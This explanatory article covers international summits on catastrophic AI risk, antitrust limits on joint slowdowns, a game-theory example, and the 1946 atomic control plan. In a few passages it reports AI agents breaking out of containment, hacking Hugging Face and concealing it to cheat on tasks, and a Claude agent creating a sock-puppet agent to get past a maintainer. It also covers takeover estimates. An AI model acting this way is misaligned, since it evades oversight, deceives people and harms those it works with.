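# High-level summits on catastrophic AI risk: why heads of government meet the chiefs of AI companies

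## What a leaders' summit on AI risk is, and who attends

A high-level summit on AI risk is a meeting at which heads of government or senior ministers talk with the heads of AI companies about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and what governments and companies should do to prevent one. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted later ones. In September 2026, the UN Security Council also discussed the subject in New York, as did the presidents of the United States and China in Washington. None of these meetings has produced a treaty. They have mostly produced legally non-binding texts, along with a few public bodies and, in September, an agreement between the United States and China to set up a line for warnings.

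The talks centre on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code and operating a computer, whereas a specialised system does one job. Companies that train frontier models are called developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. There are few developers, partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

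### The harms that governments have in mind

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of essential systems, such as electricity or payments. Existential risk is the narrower possibility of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people, was a catastrophe by this definition but far from an existential one. Speakers at summits often switch between the two terms, and much of the disagreement over AI risk depends on which one a speaker means.

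Designing a dangerous virus normally takes long training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that AI models' growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise a would-be attacker needs. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon. They add that it is hard to tell how much material obstacles, as opposed to missing knowledge, still hold novices back. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes an Anthropic report of September 2026 on users in unnamed countries who tried to use Claude, the company's model, for research that could aid in building bioweapons.

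Cyberattacks are the harm with the most evidence. AI models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders use the same tools, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more. The catastrophic version is an attack that spreads faster than defenders can respond. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI agents could take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Chan 2026, *The king and AI*, Associated Press).

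Loss of control, the least familiar of the fears, is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. According to Bengio and colleagues, three things would have to coincide. The systems would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, such as deceiving the people who test them or copying themselves to other machines. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, either because someone directed them to or because training had given them goals that nobody intended. And people would have to deploy them with enough access to do damage. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the researchers judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents lost track of what they were doing on long tasks.

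That judgement now looks dated. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents organised itself to break out of a contained environment, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-source AI models, and concealed what it was doing. According to Martin, it was trying to cheat on the tasks it had to complete. The episode does not meet the definition, because people were able to investigate it and two nonprofits wrote a postmortem, but it showed each of the three conditions in practice on a small scale.

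### Who comes, and what each brings

A head of government can commit a state. He or she can promise a law or a budget, instruct the security services, and settle a point with another leader when officials are stuck on it. Ministers do more of the talking, and they run the departments that must carry out what the leaders announce.

Company chiefs decide what their firms train and when to release it. They also know things that governments do not. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors at the Security Council. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended the White House state dinner for President Xi, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk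 after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Companies do not always send their chief. When King Charles III gathered the industry at Dumfries House in Scotland that month, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, attended for the company, according to AP's *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026).

Scientists supply an assessment that no government or company has written in its own interest. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced its publication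 on 3 February 2026, in time to inform India's summit later that month. Civil society groups, which include charities, think tanks and campaign groups, cannot commit anyone to anything, but at a summit they speak for people who are absent and publicly criticise its text. Several of them, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, also reviewed drafts of Bengio's report.

Officials, not leaders, usually write that text, over the weeks or months before a summit. At the G7 and G20, the two clubs of large economies, diplomats call these officials sherpas. They exchange drafts, put disputed phrases in square brackets, and try to leave their leaders only a few points to decide. Before Xi came to Washington, American and Chinese teams had discussed AI during trade consultations, in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. *Before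 the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met.

Governments can also use preparations for a summit to keep proposals out of its final text. More than three months before G20 leaders were due to meet, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Governments can also agree on substance but use different terms. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints both versions.

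### What a summit produces

The most common product of a summit is a declaration, a joint text that governments endorse but that is not legally binding. The Bletchley Declaration stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and named misuse, control and cybersecurity among them. A government that ignores a declaration risks at most damage to its reputation, but other governments can quote the agreed text back to it.

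A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no law or penalty enforces. Developers typically promise to publish a framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities they will test for and the steps they will take if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and found a few jurisdictions beginning to write some of these practices into law. Promises of this kind are difficult to verify, meaning that it is hard for one party to check that another is keeping them. Verification matters most where the parties face an assurance problem, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the others would too.

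Some summits lead to the creation of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. Unlike a declaration, an institute has staff who keep working after the summit ends. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, helps run the secretariat for Bengio's report.

The newest product is an incident channel, a standing line that governments can use to warn each other of a serious AI event. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create one and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what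 would happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted this gap.

### The meetings, November 2023 to December 2026

Only the gatherings at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi were AI summits in the full sense. King Charles hosted the gathering at Dumfries House, with about 30 AI leaders on the guest list (Stan, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, 2026). Leaders have also dealt with AI at meetings with broader agendas. The G7 worked on a "trusted partners" scheme (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists the G20 dates as 14 and 15 December.

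| Date | Host and place | Who came | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | Heads of government, ministers, company chiefs, scientists | Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom, Seoul | Leaders by video link, ministers, companies | Safety commitments by companies |
| February 2025 | France and India, Paris | Heads of government, ministers, company chiefs | Joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
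| February 2026 | India, New Delhi | Heads of government, ministers, company chiefs | New Delhi declaration |
| June 2026 | France, Évian (G7) | G7 leaders | Plan for a "trusted partners" scheme |
| 17 September 2026 | King Charles III, Dumfries House | Company leaders, Britain's AI minister | Talks on guiding principles |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council, New York | Ambassadors, company chiefs | Briefing |
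| 24–25 September 2026 | United States, Washington | Trump and Xi; company chiefs at the state dinner | AI dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | China, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Public statements |
| 14–15 December 2026 | United States, Miami (G20) | G20 leaders (expected) | Still to come |

### How dangerous informed people thought AI was in late 2026

Paul Christiano gave the bleakest of the prominent estimates at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, held from 9 to 11 November and hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Christiano pioneered training models on people's ratings of their answers and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless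 as a private citizen trying to stop the US army. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports his estimate as "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, and lower if governments slow it down.

A week later Christiano told a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was speaking as a private citizen and conceded that few share his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. In Toronto he drew part of his evidence from a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and when a human maintainer stood in its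 way, it created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the request. Hinton's argument was more general. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him comparing human oversight to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" and remarking that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

Alarm was common inside the companies too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the effort to make models pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. These estimates are not directly comparable. Hubinger's is about everyone dying, while Christiano's are about a takeover, over one year or three, that some or most people might survive. The coin-flip estimate also assumes development at full speed. All are personal judgements, with no past cases to check them against.

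Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks talk of extinction is absurd. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he objects that nobody has explained in convincing detail how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing every one of them. He also doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon, and argues that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading companies richer. His demand for a mechanism is fair, and it is strongest against claims of extinction. It is weaker against warnings of a takeover in Christiano's sense, which requires only that nobody can overrule the systems, and it hardly applies to an engineered pandemic, where the motive would be human.

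Another doubter, Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others, which would still be a catastrophic risk on a large enough scale. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball regards the idea of AI destroying humanity as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else, and he wants the public to challenge it. Marcus is also critical of the companies but thinks at least some of their staff are sincerely afraid. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers who find loss of control implausible tend to argue either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

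Trump, the most powerful sceptic, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted this contrast after the Washington meeting. Analysts who spoke to ABC News that week disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but pointed out that runaway AI or an AI-assisted terrorist attack would endanger both countries.

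## The argument for putting heads of government and company chiefs in one room

The argument for these meetings has seven premises:

1. An AI disaster would cross borders.
2. Companies hold the models and most of the knowledge about them.
3. Only governments can compel companies, inspect them and negotiate with rival states.
4. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may breach antitrust law, which forbids collusion.
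5. Leaders can overrule their ministries and trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another.
6. A fixed date forces decisions.
7. A public promise tells everyone what everyone else has heard.

All seven could be true without justifying a summit. Some of them are better arguments for legislation, or for a meeting of officials.

### What governments and companies each lack

Creating an international agency for AI would take political authority, which is a better reason to involve heads of government than the risk of a serious AI accident crossing borders. Few people dispute that risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought that AI agents might within six to twelve months be capable of the internet takeover he warned of, and that it could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But cross-border harm does not by itself require leaders to be involved, since technical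 agencies already coordinate air traffic and track influenza between countries mostly without them. AI has no equivalent agency. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites Anthropic's own acknowledgement that no institution has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

The premise about knowledge is also sound, but it is a weaker reason to invite a chief executive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and that laws written too early could have missed the most important risks. But engineers know the models better than their chief does, and an inspector who works beside them will learn more than a minister at a summit. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting, employee-like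 access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The chiefs mattered because they could grant this access, but no head of government had to broker it.

Companies can reverse voluntary steps, so the argument depends on governments that can compel them. Amodei wants a law modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. But a president can also meet companies without imposing any requirements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino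 (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A binding version would probably need Congress, which did not take part.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree among themselves

Even if all the leading developers wanted to slow down, they could not safely agree to do so in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, a test known as the rule of reason, but a few kinds are illegal per se, meaning the court will not hear any justification. Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that agreements to limit output are the textbook example of this. A joint pause has the same form, because competitors promise one another not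 to develop or release products.

Safety may not work as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can act independently of the federal government.

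The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. For Felstead, the main difficulty is that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause work but would also help a plaintiff prove that a pact exists.

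On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

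Companies were cautious well before the lawsuit. The International Center for Law & Economics noted that a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only released models, and suggested that antitrust concerns might limit work on unreleased ones. Constantin says companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examined the problem under Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits anti-competitive agreements but exempts some that bring wider benefits. Companies generally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify for the exemption.

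A government's presence in the room would not alone protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by officials gave oil companies no immunity. Felstead's cleanest remedy is a statute that obliges developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. New guidance from the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would protect them less but would not require a vote in Congress. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may generally petition the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. A meeting with heads of government is an obvious place to ask for a mandatory slowdown that the companies could not lawfully arrange in private.

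Washington has been cool to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established firms to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, though they too want safety talks and propose a structure for them. There was some sympathy in the Senate, where members had tried to add an exemption to a defense bill before the September debate, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption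 to defense bill*.

The suspicion is reasonable, because four firms that agree on a pace may also be agreeing to spend less on competing with one another, and outsiders would find it hard to tell prudence from collusion. For this reason Felstead, who favours a narrow mechanism for safety, opposes any general exemption. The companies may also need less than they ask for. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already offers several routes to joint safety work, with differing degrees of protection and oversight (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

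### A worked example: when assurances change behaviour

In this illustrative example with invented numbers, two developers each choose whether to be careful or to race, without seeing the other's choice. If both are careful, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the racer gets 3 and the careful developer gets 0.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. A careful developer gets 4 if the rival is also careful and 0 if it races, for an average of 4*p*. A developer that races gets 3 if the rival is careful and 2 if it also races, for an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Care is therefore the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must exceed 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would rather both were careful. If a credible assurance raises its estimate to 70%, it will choose care. A meeting can do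 the most good in this situation, which is called the assurance problem.

Coordination is harder with more rivals. Suppose there are four developers, and a careful one gets its payoff of 4 only if the other three are careful too. If those three decide independently, each must be careful with a probability of just over 87% for the chance that all three are careful to reach 2/3. An absent developer could wreck the arrangement, which is some reason to invite all four.

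If the reward for racing against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from being careful, however likely the rival is to be careful. Even a developer certain that its rival will be careful would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which talk alone cannot solve.

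A penalty can turn the dilemma back into an assurance problem, in which promises are worth making. Suppose a government fines developers 3 for racing and catches them half the time, for an expected penalty of 1.5. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 0.5, and care is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/2. Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors catch racing only a quarter of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.75 and racing is always the better choice.

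| Reward for racing against a careful rival | Expected penalty for racing | Care pays when the chance of a careful rival exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 2/3 |
| 5 | None | Never |
| 5 | 1.5 (fine of 3, detected half the time) | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.75 (fine of 3, detected a quarter of the time) | Never |

People disagree about which game AI developers are playing, and sometimes misname it. Martin writes that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. This is strictly an assurance problem, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each side would still gain by defecting even with that assurance. Anthropic has described preferences that also fit an assurance problem, saying it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Amanda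 Askell and her co-authors, whom Felstead quotes, come closer to describing a prisoner's dilemma when they write that each developer believes it is in its interest to defect.

Money is the main reason to think the reward is nearer 5. When Martin wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after their chiefs called for a slowdown. A lead could also last if AI models begin to build their own successors. But a developer that causes a catastrophe suffers from it too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good safety practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that rivals then copy them, which he calls a race to the top. If he is right, companies gain more from being careful than it seems. However, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that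 Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. A slowdown that keeps everyone in their current order is worth more to the leader than to a company trying to catch up, so the two may face different payoffs.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead attributes this to the assurance problem, since no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. A prisoner's dilemma would have produced the same result, so this one large experiment does not settle which of the two the laboratories face. Amodei gives a third explanation, that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so a pause would have achieved little and mutual care was not yet worth the 4 it is given in the example.

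Even where assurances could help, a listener has reason to doubt them. In the first version of the game, a developer that intends to race gets 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if its rival races, so it gains by promising care and breaking its word. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games with this structure in 1990. The objection that promises are easy to make and break is therefore a serious one for summits, whichever version of the game applies. A promise carries more weight when the developer has to give something up to make it, as it does when it lets evaluators into the building, or when others can check it.

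### What leaders, deadlines and an audience add

If two developers exchange assurances in private, each may still wonder whether the other believed it, and a developer that suspects it was not believed will expect its rival to race. If both speak before the same audience, that doubt largely disappears. Game theorists call the result common knowledge: everyone knows the promise, knows that the others know it, and so on.

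A summit is only one way to achieve this. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI publicly agreed with Amodei's essay within a day of its publication. But they endorsed a general idea in their own words, so each could mean something different. A summit can produce a single text, with governments as witnesses.

The classic source for the claim that leaders can do what ministries cannot is *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) by the political scientist Robert Putnam. Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table, and at another with the legislators, ministries and interest groups at home whose consent the deal needs. Putnam called all the deals that could win this consent the win-set. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a leader bargain, because the leader can truthfully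 say that parliament will accept no further concessions, but if both win-sets are small, they may not overlap.

His main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, some officials already wanted the policy for domestic reasons but were too weak to get it. Foreign pressure, and the concessions that came with it, helped them win. Finance officials who could discuss only budgets could not have offered a change in oil policy in exchange for economic stimulus.

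AI policy divides governments in similar ways. Antitrust officials worry about collusion, security officials about misuse, and trade officials about losing a market. Ferguson himself noted that Trump, not the FTC, would set AI policy for the federal government. A president could therefore settle a dispute between agencies to make a deal abroad. But a president cannot order Congress to pass a law, or stop consumers and state attorneys general from suing. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it approved at home. An American promise of mandatory limits on developers would run that risk.

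Deadlines seem to get ministries to act. At the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, leaders told ministers to produce a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. Energy and environment ministers delivered it at their meeting on 30 and 31 October, with 21 commitments (Kirton 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). But the plan was for something the governments already wanted. Negotiators facing a deadline may also be tempted to drop difficult issues so that they have something to sign.

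The speed of AI progress is a further problem. METR has found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between annual summits. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act. Annual summits are faster than that, but still slow compared with AI progress.

### Do governments keep the promises their leaders make?

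The fullest evidence comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has published annual reports on compliance since 1996. For Kananaskis, its analysts chose 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and searched public sources for what each member had done on each by 1 June 2026. A member scored +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group converts the average scores to percentages, with −1 as 0%, 0 as 50% and +1 as 100%.

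The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average compliance score of +0.61, or 80%, down from 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for 2023. The European Union scored highest, at 95%, and Japan lowest, at 65%. Britain scored 90% and the United States 73%.

Kirton puts compliance with the G7's AI promises since 2018 at 92%, against 78% for all subjects over the group's whole history, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But the 92% is an average of only four assessed promises from his count of 127, which also includes some on quantum technology. The assessed promise from 2018 concerned programmes to retrain workers, and the one from 2019 was to continue exploring ways to share research. Among the 20 promises from Kananaskis, those on AI dealt with its adoption by small businesses and its use in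 energy systems. A government could keep all of these promises without asking a developer to delay a model.

The scoring method has other weaknesses. Half marks for work in progress raise the average, and the analysts record what a government did after a summit but not whether it would have done the same anyway. Vague promises are also easier to keep. The leaders' reaffirmed "commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" scored 81%, while a promise to develop a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard, scored 31%. Still, the spread of scores shows that the group is willing to give governments failing marks, and its report invites corrections.

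Members of the group have noticed some of this themselves. Dobson, in *G7 France*, found that high compliance on development consistently came from low-cost actions directly within leaders' control. Coverage is also thin on other subjects. The climate chapter of *G7 France* reports 74% compliance, based on 103 of 571 promises. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may comply with treaties mainly because the treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. On that reading, the G7 figures are fair evidence that governments carry out modest promises, but almost no evidence of whether they would keep a costly promise to restrain their own companies.

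### Announcements, officials and respectability

Critics also say that summits reward announcements over results. Leaders get publicity on the day, while any failure emerges months later, often under a successor. Even specialists can judge a summit by its announcements. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, praised the June 2026 meeting the day after it ended, citing its 182 public commitments before any government had had time to carry them out. A summit can reduce the problem by naming the office responsible for each promise and a date on which it must report, although leaders will still want good headlines.

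Officials and technical bodies already do most of the work without leaders. Yudina, in *G7 France*, found that compliance with the leaders' promises on Ukraine coincided with how active the G7's foreign ministers were. Ministers may get promises carried out, or governments may do more of everything when a war is going badly, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations. For AI, evaluators can test models and antitrust lawyers can draft guidance without any leader present. But officials get stuck when two agencies want opposite things, or when the next step needs money or a new law. Leaders are therefore needed occasionally, which is a better argument for bringing them in to settle a prepared question than for holding an annual gathering with no decision to make.

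The worry that summits make companies look respectable is harder to answer. A chief executive photographed beside a president looks like a partner in public safety, however the company behaves afterwards. Companies may also influence the agenda, as critics of Bletchley alleged. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The White House meeting of 29 September fits this criticism well. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

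Defenders can rightly reply that the companies were racing before anyone invited them and that shutting them out would not slow them down. But this justifies a meeting only if the government gets something in return for the publicity. After the accord, the US government was considering whether to make it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In November Amodei, whose company had taken part, was still calling for legislation on testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

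## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

The most ambitious attempt so far to put a dangerous new technology under international control began with a meeting of leaders. In November 1945, three months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued a declaration in Washington. They gave three reasons for international control: the weapons were more destructive than any before them, there was no adequate defence against them, and no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and from then on delegates negotiated. Truman and Stalin never met again after the Potsdam conference of July 1945, where Truman had avoided telling Stalin plainly about the bomb.

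### Five consultants and their report

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare a proposal for the commission. The committee gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that owned dams and sold electricity. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. The other three were industrial executives: Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, technical director of Monsanto Chemical; and Harry Winne, in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. After about seven weeks they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

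All five endorsed the whole text, so readers have to infer who contributed what. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits Oppenheimer with most of it, and he was the obvious source of the physics on which the plan depends. Lilienthal and the executives knew how to run large organisations, which probably explains why the proposed agency looks so much like a company, with property to lease, by-products to sell and careers to offer. Thomas, a chemist, and Winne also knew atomic plants from their firms' work on the wartime bomb project. But the government owned the plants, so it could offer to hand them over without shareholders' consent.

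### How control would have worked

The consultants first looked for a good system of inspection but concluded that inspection alone would fail. Peaceful and military atomic work use mostly the same materials and plants, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able scientists would want such a job, and less able ones would not recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle.

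They proposed instead that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the dangerous stages of production. It would begin with uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, by surveying the world's deposits, owning or leasing them, and running the mines and refineries. It would do the same with thorium, because a country that already had some uranium could use thorium to make more explosive material.

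The Authority would also own every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still do work that could not produce a bomb, such as making medical tracers and running small research reactors. Later they could run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" this fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which the consultants believed would make it very hard to use in a bomb. They expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants.

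Under this division, cheating would be much easier to recognise. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. In the consultants' words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The Authority would still carry out some inspections, but much of this would happen during other work, such as its engineers' visits to power stations to give technical advice. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to allow access.

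The Authority would have at most a token guard, so any government could seize the plants on its own soil. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized its share, all the others would be alarmed, and they could use similar plants of their own to respond.

The United States would give up its lead in stages. It would share some theoretical knowledge during the negotiations, more once the Authority existed, and the design of the bomb last. Physical control would also pass in stages, first of raw materials, then of production plants, and finally of explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

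### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote parts of the proposal. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, Truman picked a negotiator who could win domestic support for a deal, but whose changes made it harder for other countries to accept.

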